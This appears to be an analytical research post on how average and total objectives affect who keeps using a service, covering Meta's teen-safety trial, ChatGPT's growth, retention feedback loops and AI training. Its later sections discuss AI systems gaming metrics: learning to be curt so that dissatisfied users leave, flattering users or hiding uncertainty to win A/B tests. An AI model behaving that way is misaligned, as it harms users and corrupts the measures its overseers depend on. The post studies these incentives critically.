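In 2021 Instagram introduced "Take a Break", a reminder that suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session and that users had to switch on themselves. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that about two in every 1,000 teenage users took up features of this kind (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*).

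Volichenko's team wanted the reminder on by default for younger teenagers. Leadership refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, explains that these metrics covered how long and how often people use Meta's products. Volichenko worked on the team in 2022 and 2023, so time spent still affected what Meta built then, even if the company had already dropped its formal goals for it.

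Default settings make a big difference to total use. Suppose a million teenagers use an app every day. If 0.2% of them switch on a reminder and it cuts their use by ten minutes each, total use falls by 20,000 minutes a day. If the reminder is on by default and half of them leave it on and heed it, total use falls by 5 million minutes a day, with the same number of users.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to the focus on a single feature and pointed out Meta has introduced many others. He also said that uptake was lower than he had hoped and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The reminder has been on by default for teenagers since 2024.

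The evidence that Meta sacrificed safety to increase total use is stronger for time per user than for membership. Volichenko described a proposal that Meta turned down to protect its metrics. The evidence about children under 13 includes documents on the value of attracting them young and testimony that Meta made little effort to find them. Both are consistent with Meta wanting to keep these users. However, some of the documents are about ten years old, and lawyers opposing Meta selected them.

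### The settlement

The trial ended after eight days without a verdict, when Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the terms, which needed a court's approval. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restriction. Meta must also do more to detect and remove children under 13. The daily limit and overnight block reduce time per user, while removing children under 13 reduces the number of users.

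The settlement needs both a limit on hours and the removal of under-13s. If it only limited hours, Meta would still have a reason to recruit more children, because each one could add as much as two hours a day. Meta would still have a reason to get 13-year-olds to spend more time if the settlement only removed under-13s.

The settlement's terms also depend on competitors. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops from two hours to one. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying the same amount between them. If only Instagram limits daily use, some teenagers will probably spend the rest of the evening on TikTok. Meta would lose those minutes without the teenagers spending any less time on their phones.

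### Reaching people whom an average leaves out

Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week lowers its average time per user but still adds to the total. A company judged by totals so has a reason to make its product cheap, simple and available in more places, so that these people can use it. If the product is useful, this is an advantage of using a total instead of an average.

ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, roughly 10% of the world's population, and Turley concluded that there was "90% left to go". According to Turley, about a third of ChatGPT's growth up to then had come from removing obstacles to access. One of the most effective changes was letting people use it without logging in. Another third of the growth came from features such as search, and the rest from better models.

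OpenAI at first charged for GPT-4 because it couldn't serve the model to everyone. When GPT-4o made that affordable, OpenAI offered the new model for free, and Turley says that both revenue and retention rose. The company has also sold a cheaper subscription, which was available in 171 countries by January 2026 and cost $8 a month in the United States. Measures like these tend to bring in people who pay little and visit rarely, so a manager judged by revenue or hours per user would have had a reason to oppose them.

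Light users may also become heavier ones. Turley says that many people need months to work out what ChatGPT can do for them, and that some who leave come back later. Measuring average use in their first month would make adding them look like a mistake.

How strongly a total rewards reaching people depends on what the company adds up. A person who uses a service for 5 minutes a week adds 5 to total minutes, while someone who uses it for 10 hours adds 600. If both cost the same to recruit, a company maximising total minutes gains 120 times as much from the second. Each adds one to a count of weekly users. The count is therefore the better measure of reach, though a company can inflate it with people who open the app once a week and get nothing from it.

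### Costs, rivals and advertisers

Each extra user of a chatbot costs money to serve, because every answer takes time on expensive processors. Turley describes OpenAI's supply of these processors as "zero sum", and says the company originally introduced subscriptions as a graceful way to turn people away when it was at capacity. Unlike a count of users, a total of revenue minus costs falls with each user who costs more than they bring in, so a company that maximizes this total gains from losing those users.

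When capacity is scarce, maximising a total can mean excluding people even if everyone covers their own costs. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of processor time a month. A free user takes 0.1 hours and brings in $0.20 from advertising, while a subscriber takes 2 hours and pays $20. The company can serve 10,000 free users and earn $2,000, or serve 500 subscribers and earn $10,000. If enough subscribers are waiting, it maximises revenue by serving only subscribers, but it maximises the number of users by serving only free users. Turley calls it naive to rank new features by revenue per processor, and says that OpenAI gives priority to its existing users. This policy protects existing users' access but doesn't help people who have none.

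Totals also count people whom a company takes from its rivals. Somebody who switches from Gemini to ChatGPT adds one to OpenAI's users, just as a first-time chatbot user does, but only the first-time user gains access to the technology.

Advertising can cover the cost of serving people who would never subscribe, which is OpenAI's stated reason for introducing it. But advertisers pay much more to reach some people than others. In the last quarter of 2023, Meta reported revenue of $68.44 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada and $5.52 per user in Asia-Pacific. A company that maximises total advertising revenue would therefore give up twelve users in Asia-Pacific to keep one in the United States or Canada. OpenAI planned to test advertisements first with adults in the United States, and to show none to anyone it believed to be under 18. Teenagers on the free plan would add to its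 user numbers and costs but not its advertising revenue.

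## How a system's quality changes who keeps using it

A service can lose most of a group of users without refusing anyone or wanting them to leave. Suppose a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with non-native speakers, who are a minority of its users, and some of them get frustrated and stop using it. The company then retrains the recogniser on recordings from its remaining users. Fewer of these recordings come from non-native speakers, so the next version makes even more mistakes with them, and more of them leave.

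The mathematics of this feedback goes back to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) and *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019). The tutorial *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls it a *sampling feedback loop*.

### One pace for two kinds of pupil

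Both of the original papers use the same equation for the number of users in each group:

Users next month = users this month × share who stay + newcomers

The share of the group that stays falls as the group's *loss* rises. Loss is a number, such as an error rate, that measures how badly the system serves the group. The number of newcomers is constant, and the operator regularly retrains the system to minimise the average loss of its current users.

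A numerical example from Hashimoto and colleagues can be adapted to tutoring. Suppose half of a service's pupils learn best at a slow pace, scored as −1, and half at a fast pace, scored as +1. The software must use one pace for everybody, and a pupil's loss is the square of the gap between that pace and their own. The average loss is lowest when the pace is 0, the average of the pupils' ideal paces, which gives every pupil a loss of 1. The share who stay each month is e^(−loss), or about 37%. If 1,000 new pupils of each kind arrive every month, each group holds steady at about 1,582.

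Suppose the fast group gets slightly bigger. The pace moves towards it, so fast pupils stay a little more often and slow pupils a little less. At first, this multiplies the difference between the groups by about 1.1 each month, so a lead of 20 pupils grows to 22. In the long run the pace approaches +1. Slow pupils then have a loss of nearly 4, and although a thousand still enrol every month, only about 2% stay from one month to the next.

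The multiplier in this example is the share who stay plus twice the sensitivity of that share to loss, or 0.37 + 2 × 0.37 = 1.11. If 40% stayed, and an extra point of loss lowered that by only 10 percentage points, the multiplier would be 0.6. The lead would then shrink, because equal numbers of newcomers would bring the groups closer in size. So the feedback pushes a group out when better service for one group makes service much worse for the other, and when people's decisions to stay depend strongly enough on how well the system serves them.

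### A simulation and a survey

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that starts out about equally accurate for two groups of the same size. Small random differences led it to favor one group, and after 500 rounds almost none of the users came from the other. The losing group still had users, because a thousand newcomers joined it every round and the fraction who stayed was equal to the classifier's accuracy for that group. The best classifier for one group is right only half the time for the other, which would keep the losing group at about 2,000 users. Its share of all users fell almost to zero because hardly anyone left the favored group, which grew to many times that size.

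Their remedy is *distributionally robust optimization*, which trains the system for the least favourable plausible mix of users instead of the current mix. Training gives no weight to users whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the square of any excess above it. The operator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%, while under ordinary training the minority's accuracy usually fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. However, the method can treat faulty or malicious data as if it came from a badly served minority.

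Hashimoto and colleagues had 1,000 online workers each retype ten tweets with the help of an autocomplete system. The tweets were in either African-American English or Standard-American English, and the systems had been trained on different mixes of the two. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers put these answers into the retention equation to estimate what would happen over time.

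For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English. If those retention rates lasted, the service would eventually have twice as many users writing in African-American English, because the share leaving in each period would halve. However, the workers were copying tweets the researchers assigned, and people who say they would keep using a product may not.

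### Fairness rules and the reasons people leave

Zhang and colleagues prove that once a group's share of the users starts to fall, it keeps falling, as long as the system serves each group better when its share rises. (The proof assumes a growing system that starts with the groups in proportion to their arrivals.) In the long run, the sizes of groups a and b depend on how many people arrive and what share leave:

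Users in a / users in b = (arrivals in a / arrivals in b) × (share of b who leave / share of a who leave)

If each month the same number of people join groups A and B, but 10% of A and 20% of B leave, A ends up twice as large as B.

Common fairness rules may not prevent this. The paper considers three rules, which are using the same cut-off score for both groups, accepting the same share of each group, and equalising their false positive rates. In simulations where people left because of errors, all three rules produced a population that was mostly one group, sometimes even when more newcomers belonged to the other. Equalising the groups' losses kept each group's share of the population in line with its share of newcomers, because the same share of each group then left.

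A rule therefore has to equalise whatever makes people leave across groups. If people stopped using a lender because it rejected them, accepting the same share of each group would keep the proportions steady. Operators rarely know exactly why people leave, so it is hard to choose the right rule. De Pasquale and colleagues add that a one-time correction may not last, because the feedback continues.

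Keeping the groups in proportion also doesn't guarantee that anyone gets better service. Suppose 1,000 people join each group every month, while 10% of one group and 20% of the other leave. The groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. If the operator makes the service worse for the larger group until 20% of its members leave each month too, the groups have equal losses and both settle at 5,000, but neither gets better service than before.

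### Minimising a total loss

Zhang and colleagues describe their objective both as total expected loss and as average loss. The difference doesn't matter within a single round of training, because the list of users is fixed, so the same feedback would occur if the operator trained on total loss.

The difference matters when the operator compares periods or versions with different numbers of users. The total loss falls when anyone with a loss above zero leaves. Since a loss is never negative, the lowest possible total is zero, which a service can reach by having no users. A company that counts complaints has the same problem, since complaints fall when unhappy customers leave.

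When people leave, a summed loss falls, but a summed benefit usually falls too, which counts as a worse result. Suppose ten pupils each have a loss of 2, so the total loss is 20. If five leave, it falls to 10, which looks like an improvement. Now suppose the lessons are worth 5 points to each pupil, minus their loss. The same departures cut the total benefit from 30 to 15, which looks like a failure. The results differ because the two totals have different zero levels. Summing losses puts the zero at perfect service, so everyone who gets less than that counts against the operator.

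The average loss improves only when a pupil with an above-average loss leaves, so minimising the total rewards exclusion even more broadly.

### Average quality and user numbers in the long run

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models both average quality and the number of users. One unit of new users, which could be a million people, arrives in each period. The system gives each user recommendations of quality q, between 0 and 1. At the end of the period, the user leaves for good with probability (1 − q) × (1 − e), where e is anything else that makes the user likely to stay, such as their personality or job. The system can't observe e, but it can distinguish two segments of users, high and low, and may serve them differently.

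After long enough, the system reaches a steady state in which departures equal arrivals for every type of user:

Users of a type × (1 − q) × (1 − e) = arrivals of that type

Dividing both sides by (1 − e) leaves the number of users multiplied by 1 − q, which is how far their recommendations fall short of perfect quality. Adding this up over all types gives the total shortfall. It equals a number K that depends only on who arrives. If there are m users and their average quality is A, the total shortfall is also m × (1 − A), so:

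A = 1 − K / m

The algorithm does not affect K, so an algorithm that retains more users in the long run also has higher average quality. The sum of quality is the number of users, m, times the average quality, A. This equals m − K, so it also rises with the number of users. An operator would therefore choose the same algorithm whether it wanted the highest average, the highest sum or the most users.

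Total loss would be a useless measure here because better recommendations reduce each person's loss but also keep more people using the system, and in the steady state the two effects cancel exactly.

### A successful test of a worse algorithm

The average and the number of users can still mislead before the system reaches a steady state. Ma simulates a system in which all four combinations of segment and e arrive in equal numbers, which makes K equal to 8/3. The old algorithm has a quality of 0.75 for the high segment and 0.25 for the low one. A new algorithm raises the low segment's quality to about 0.44 and lowers the high segment's to about 0.70.

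| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first period | New algorithm, steady state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users in the high segment | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.49 |
| Users in the low segment | 1.78 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| All users | 7.11 | 7.11 | 6.86 |
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |

An A/B test lasting one period would favour the new algorithm, because average quality rises and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. The number of users then rises for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh. It becomes clear only later that the new algorithm is worse on both counts.

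The low segment responds quickly because its users come and go quickly. Users in the high segment tend to stay a long time, so a small increase in the share who leave takes many periods to have its full effect. Nobody's recommendations change between the first period and the steady state. Average quality falls from 0.637 to 0.611 only because the low segment grows from 25% to about 35% of all users.

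### Refusing the low segment

Suppose the operator can now control who joins, and it keeps the old algorithm but refuses everyone in the low segment. Half as many people arrive, and K falls from 8/3 to 4/3. Average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.75, but the number of users falls from 7.11 to 5.33 and the sum of quality falls from 4.44 to 4. The operator therefore has a reason to refuse these people if it is judged by average quality, and to admit them if it is judged by the number of users or the sum of quality.

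In this model, serving the low segment badly has a different effect from refusing it, because new people keep arriving and count towards the average until they leave. If the operator lets the segment's quality fall almost to zero, the segment's users drop from 1.78 to 1.33, and average quality also falls, from 0.625 to 0.60. The averaged and summed objectives therefore agree when quality alone decides who stays, but conflict when the operator can also control who gets in.

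This agreement depends on Ma's assumption that departures are proportional to the shortfall in quality. Suppose instead that the share who leave is the *square* of the shortfall, and that e plays no role. With the old algorithm, there are 8.89 units of users with an average quality of 0.70. If the low segment's quality falls almost to zero, there are 8.5 units with an average of about 0.706. Badly served people now leave so quickly that few are around to lower the average, so the operator can improve it by driving them away. (Whether a trained system would learn to do so is a separate question.)

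An operator may also care more about revenue than about quality or the number of users. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a platform whose most profitable content may leave people less satisfied. The platform can't influence users who have stopped visiting. If people become less likely to return after a break, the platform usually earns less, but its best strategy may be to keep them more satisfied so that they don't stop visiting. Users may then visit more overall.

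### Conditions under which both groups stay

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that determine whether a recommender keeps both of two groups of users. In its model, one group prefers popular items and the other prefers niche ones. The system uses each visitor's features to guess which group they belong to. A correct guess makes people in the visitor's group more likely to visit in future, and a wrong guess makes them less likely to.

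The two groups can't both disappear, because the best available classifier is never worse than guessing for both at once. In the baseline simulation, the niche group was at risk if more than 35% of people preferred popular items. Niche users eventually stopped visiting when half of people preferred popular items, but both groups stayed when a quarter did. The popular group could push the niche group out without being a majority, probably because its average features were further from zero and had more influence on the classifier. If the groups' features are different enough, the system keeps both whatever their proportions.

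The threshold can change over time. In one simulation, half the people preferred popular items and the threshold started at 53%, so both groups visited more and more often. As they did, the threshold fell to 49%, and the niche group declined and didn't recover. An early rise in niche users' visits therefore doesn't guarantee that they will stay.

Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular items. Users counted as having left if they were inactive for 30 days in a row. If equal numbers of both kinds arrived and these rates continued, there would eventually be two listeners who preferred popular items for every one who preferred niche items. The logs don't show why people left, and the niche group's eventual disappearance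 comes from a simulation fitted to the data. But the people who left had tended to click on items further down the list, which fits the idea that the platform was ranking their favourites too low.

How bad this is for niche listeners depends on where they go. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, Su and Dean (2024) study several services that compete for the same users, each learning only from the people who choose it. Services tend to specialise under these conditions. In the tutoring example, one service could adopt the slow pace and another the fast one. Every pupil's loss would then fall from 1 to 0, and the slow pupils' move away from the fast service would be a good thing. But Su and Dean's method guarantees only that small adjustments can't improve the outcome, so a better division of users between services may still exist.

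### Total matches or retained users

Dating and recruitment sites often rank people to maximize the total number of matches. Although this objective is a sum, it can still drive many users away. It counts a popular person's fiftieth match the same as someone else's first, so it tends to give most of the attention to people who are already popular. In data from a large Japanese dating platform, the first few matches make the most difference to whether someone returns the following month.

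Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, propose ranking people by how much a match would improve both people's chances of staying. Suppose one match would raise a person's chance of staying from 50% to 70%, and another would raise a different person's from 94% to 95%. Each match adds one to the total number of matches, but the first adds 0.2 to the expected number of retained users and the second adds only 0.01.

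In a simulation with 1,000 people on each side, their method retained the most users, although it produced only about 70% as many matches as the match-maximising method. The match-maximising method retained about as many users as random ranking. A fairness rule that showed people in proportion to how likely they were to match also retained fewer users than their method, because people differ in how many matches they need to be satisfied.

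Maximising retention had a less clear advantage in simulations based on the dating platform's data, where matches were rare. It still retained the most users, but maximising matches did better than both random ranking and the fairness rule. Kishimoto and colleagues measured retention as a share of all initial users. A system can't improve that figure by losing its least satisfied users, because they stay in the denominator.

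*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) has since tested a simpler version of the idea in a live experiment on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job platform where recruiters message candidates. For about half of some 6,000 recruiters, the platform moved candidates up the list if they had recently received fewer than three messages and had a reasonable chance of a match. The analysis covered about 20,000 candidates on each side of the comparison.

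Over four weeks, the odds that a candidate left were about 4% lower with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). If 20% of candidates would otherwise have left, a reduction of that size would lower the share to about 19.3%. Total matches were 5.4% higher, also not a significant difference, so there was no sign that improving retention requires giving up matches. Ute and colleagues also found no evidence that more companies left.

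The true effect could be larger than this estimate. Recruiters from both halves of the experiment could see the same candidate, which would make the measured difference smaller. Among the roughly 12,600 candidates seen by only one kind of recruiter, the odds of leaving were about 5% lower, though this was not statistically significant either. Four weeks may also be too short, since in Ma's simulation the number of users took seven periods just to fall back to its old level.

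## Which membership incentive a trained AI system acquires

An AI tutor can raise its average rating by driving away its unhappiest pupils, but it will learn to do so only if its training responds to the rise. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. They built three small simulations to find out when a learning algorithm picks up an incentive like the tutor's. In each, the algorithm can improve its results either by doing its task better or by changing the data it will face later.

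### Three simulations

In the first simulation, the algorithm predicts two random numbers at each step, both of which average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best guess is 0 for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. A guess of just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss.

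Ordinary training almost never led to guesses above 0.5, because it adjusts each guess to reduce the current loss. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the guesses often went above 0.5. Learners that happened to guess high had a lower loss by the time the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

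The second simulation is a repeated game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and earns it one point in the next round. The agent trains only on the current round's reward, so it should always refuse to cooperate. It refused under ordinary training, but with a large population and frequent comparisons it often learned to cooperate. Being curt with an unhappy pupil has the same structure, since it lowers today's ratings but raises the average once the pupil has left.

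Training on immediate rewards doesn't reliably hide an incentive to influence the future. Some agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every round. One likely reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it receives the extra point when the comparison happens. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can produce a similar error without any outer loop. From a starting point chosen to make this possible, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs.

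Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up the half point then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the outer loop no longer favours it. This brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, although small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

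The third simulation is a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the system chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Types of user who like the top article become more likely to visit and grow more interested in whatever the system puts there. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy in predicting clicks.

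With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, there was less change with the outer loop than without it.

Selecting for accuracy made the simulated user base shift faster, but this isn't evidence of deliberate exclusion. The simulation is built so that the user base shifts with or without the outer loop, usually ending up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Context swapping didn't help here, probably because the copies of the environment diverge and then need different recommendations.

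The simulation also can't separate the effect of rewarding an average from that of rewarding a total, because one user arrives at each step no matter how many others the system has driven away. The number of correct predictions in 1,000 steps is therefore always 1,000 times the average per step.

### The two parts of the training signal

Training improves a system by small adjustments, and each adjustment can change both how well people fare and who is there. Let p be the probability that a particular person uses the service, s their score if they do, and k the cost of serving them. If Δ stands for a small change and n is the expected number of users, then in a large service:

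Change in the total = sum of p × Δs + sum of Δp × (s − k)

Change in the average = [sum of p × Δs + sum of Δp × (s − A)] / n

The sum of p × Δs is the gain from serving people better, and it is the same for both objectives apart from the division by n. The other sum is the membership term. The average weights each change in membership by the person's score minus the average, while the total weights it by their score minus the cost of serving them.

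Suppose 100 users score 8 and 100 score 2, and the system drives away half of the low scorers without changing anyone else's score.

| Objective | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of current users | 5 | 6 |
| Total score of current users | 1,000 | 900 |
| Total score minus a cost of 3 per user | 400 | 450 |
| Expected sum over 32 random current users | 160 | 192 |
| Average over the original 200, counting leavers as 0 | 5 | 4.5 |

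When the 50 people leave, the plain total falls, but a total that subtracts 3 per user rises, because each of them contributed only 2.

The sum over 32 users matters because engineers usually train on batches of a fixed size. The sum of the scores in a batch is 32 times their average, so summing the scores instead of averaging them changes the size of each adjustment but not its direction. An objective that an engineer calls a total can therefore reward exclusion. To get a real total, the engineer must multiply the batch's average by the current number of users, which gives 1,000 before the departures and 900 after.

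Keeping leavers in the denominator also removes the reward for exclusion in this example, because the denominator stays at 200 and the average is the total divided by a constant. But counting leavers as 0 assumes they get nothing elsewhere. If each of them would score 3 without the service, the average over all 200 people rises to 5.25, and they are better off leaving.

Batches often consist of conversations instead of people. Suppose the users who score 8 have four conversations a day and those who score 2 have one. The average per conversation is then 6.8. It rises to about 7.3 if half of the dissatisfied users leave, or if they all stay but come only every other day. An average per conversation can therefore reward a system for discouraging people from using it, even if nobody leaves.

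A system can learn any of this only if its training connects its actions with later changes in p. Common training methods differ in whether they can make that connection.

### Training on a fixed set of prompts

If developers train a chatbot on a fixed set of prompts, its answers don't affect who sends the next prompt. Every Δp is zero, so the only remaining gain comes from serving people better. The averaged and summed objectives then agree, as *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) notes for tests of search engines and recommenders.

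*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on stored prompts. Users could mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained a model to predict these reactions, then rewarded the chatbot for answers predicted to get them, as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love got these reactions at a 28% higher rate. Too much weight on Love could also produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

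This training gave the chatbot no way to benefit from a user leaving, but Han and colleagues chose Love reactions as the signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to stay. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The chatbot therefore learned behaviour linked to retention, although its training included no data on who stayed.

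If Meta had rewarded the chatbot for the predicted chance that a user returns, the score itself would have been a prediction of membership, and fixed prompts would not have hidden the incentive to retain people. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

Fixed prompts can also make a bias against some users harmless. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, on identical answers to users who were described differently. ArmoRM raised its scores most for distressed users (+0.76), while Skywork lowered its scores most for them (−1.12). The paper concludes that a chatbot trained with Skywork learns to give such users low priority.

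I doubt this follows if the prompts are fixed. If Skywork subtracts the same amount from the score of every answer to a distressed user, the ranking of those answers doesn't change. The penalty matters once the system can influence who stays, because it lowers s for those users, so losing them raises the average. It would also matter if developers kept only the highest-scoring conversations for further training, since few of those would be with distressed users.

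### Repeated retraining

Developers can also retrain a system regularly on data from its current users, which creates the feedback loop described earlier. Membership then changes over time, but each round of retraining treats the current users as given and does not account for how the adjustments will change who uses the system.

*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the data they are later used on. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a model's *performative risk* as its expected loss on the data that results from deploying it, which includes any effect the model has on who its users are. Repeated retraining instead minimises each new model's loss on the data that resulted from deploying the previous one. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes that under certain conditions this process settles at a fixed point. The model is then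 the best one for the users it attracts, though another model might attract other users and have a lower loss on them.

For example, the service with equal numbers of slow and fast pupils could eventually cut its average loss from 1 to nearly zero by switching to the fast pace and waiting for most of the slow pupils to leave. But retraining on equal groups would never lead it to do this.

The membership term can vanish even when an objective accounts for who leaves. The competing services that Su and Dean study each adjust only to their own users, yet they end up where no small adjustment would lower the total loss across all users. A user who switches after a tiny change was almost indifferent between the two services, so switching hardly affects their loss. The membership term need not vanish when an objective covers only one service's users, because someone who is indifferent about leaving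 may still be far below the average, and their departure would raise it.

How far membership can shift also depends on how many people choose by quality. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), a fraction τ of choices follow a fixed preference for a platform, and the rest go to whichever platform has the lowest loss for that user. If τ is 0.6 and half of all people prefer a given platform, its share of users stays between 30% and 70%, however good or bad its model is.

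Retraining could also sort chatbot users by their politics, according to Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of a language model on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. Depending on the model family, the copies then chose different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree. In one smaller experiment, drawing all the feedback from the general population cut the share of different answers from 31.9% to 3.8%.

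Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models by political fit, with each model moving towards the average feedback of its current users. Small initial differences between the models grew, and so did the differences between their audiences. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, most of this divergence disappeared.

None of the four models benefits from losing users. Each moves towards the average opinion of its audience, whether that audience is 50 people or 5,000, and people who disagree then find it less appealing. Shuffling the feedback leaves people free to choose a model but breaks the link between a model's audience and its training.

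### Reward over a user's whole stay

Reinforcement learning can reward a system for everything that happens while one user stays. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models an algorithm that maximises the total time a user spends engaged during a session, with later interactions counting for less. Engagement time can't be negative, so the algorithm never gains by ending a session early.

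A system trained this way has an incentive to keep the users it has. It has no incentive to recruit new ones, because people who never start a session are not in its data. It also has no incentive to drive anyone away to raise the average across users, because the reward for one user's stay doesn't depend on anyone else's.

If developers average the rewards over a pupil's stay instead of adding them up, the system gains when the pupil quits before the lessons they would like least. A summed reward can also favour an early exit if the developers subtract enough from every rating to make some of them negative.

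Even without such a subtraction, a summed reward can make a system treat some users with less care. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) considers platforms that risk losing a user each time they displease that user, such as a company whose e-mails each have some value but may make the recipient unsubscribe. Suppose a subscriber is worth 5 points a week and 5% of subscribers leave each week, so the average stay is 20 weeks. An extra weekly e-mail would add 1 point a week but raise the share who leave to 10%, which cuts the average stay to 10 weeks.

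A system rewarded week by week sends the extra e-mail, because 6 points are more than 5. A system rewarded over the whole stay doesn't, because 10 weeks at 6 points come to 60, and without the e-mail the total is 100. But if a subscriber is worth only half a point a week, the extra e-mail raises the total from 10 to 15. The system will then risk losing this subscriber for a small extra reward, even though it gains nothing from the departure itself.

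### Learning across users over a long horizon

A system with a longer horizon can also get credit for what happens later with other users, so the whole membership term affects its reward. If the reward is each day's average added up over time, as in Hurka's A2, the system has an incentive to drive away people who score below average. If the reward is each day's total, it has an incentive to keep and recruit anyone whose presence raises the total.

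Whether a system benefits from driving people away can depend on how far ahead it looks, because doing so often lowers its score at first. Suppose being curt with dissatisfied users lowers today's average by 0.5, but raises the average by 1 on every later day because they have left. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before, the later gains are worth γ / (1 − γ), which exceeds the initial loss if γ is above one third. A system that considers only today (γ = 0) has no reason to be curt.

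Optimizing for long-term results can also help a system avoid losing people. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) models a platform where creators leave if too few people watch them and viewers leave if the content doesn't suit them. An algorithm that considers only immediate results sends all viewers to their favourite creators. Some creators then get too few viewers and quit, and the viewers who depended on them may also leave. An algorithm that optimizes for long-term results accounts for these departures.

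Individual departures are hard to learn from in a large service. In the example with 200 users, the average rises by 0.015 when one dissatisfied person leaves. With a million users in the same proportions, it rises by 0.000003, which nobody could detect among random fluctuations. But an outer loop that compares versions of a system can detect the effect of a general habit of curtness.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

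Developers often release an update only if it improves some measure in an A/B test. Repeating this selects for updates that raise the measure, like a simple form of evolution. It also resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an update that passes and 0 for one that fails. An update can pass because it changes which users stay, even if the developers trained it only on fixed prompts.

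For a chatbot, the measure probably includes whether people come back. A version can score well by being more helpful, but also by flattering people, ending each answer with a suggestion for the next question, or hiding its uncertainty so they don't try a competitor. OpenAI's HH version, which people returned to more often, won its A/B test despite the flattery.

Whether a test rewards exclusion depends on the denominator. In the example with 200 users, a version that drives away half the dissatisfied users wins 6 to 5 if developers compare the average scores of users who are still active. It loses 4.5 to 5 if they divide by everyone assigned to each version and count users who left as 0.

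Meta's 28% increase was in the rate per message, which can also rise when people leave. Suppose 0.1% of a million messages get a Love reaction, and a new version drives away people who would have sent 200,000 of those messages and given no reactions. The rate rises by 25%, although the number of reactions hasn't changed. This may not have happened at Meta, but counting reactions per assigned user would rule it out.

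Reporting the number of people as well as a rate makes such changes easier to see. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. A new ranking method raised same-day repeat views of saved items per user by 0.65% and the number of users with such views by 0.93%. If "per user" means everyone in the group, total repeat views rose by 0.65%, and users with repeat views averaged slightly fewer each. If it means only users with repeat views, the total rose by about 1.6%.

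A/B tests exert little optimisation pressure, because testing an update yields only about one bit of information, namely whether to keep it. A company that tests five updates a month gets about 60 bits a year. By comparison, Meta's training on Love reactions took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. A/B tests have therefore probably shaped chatbots' behaviour much less than training has.

Automation is increasing this pressure for recommender systems. At YouTube, language-model agents now propose changes to the video recommender, write the code, test the changes on stored data and run live tests of the most promising ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that this raised the number of experiments from one to ten a week to about 100. The agents also read the results of earlier experiments before proposing new ones, so a single result can influence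 many later decisions.

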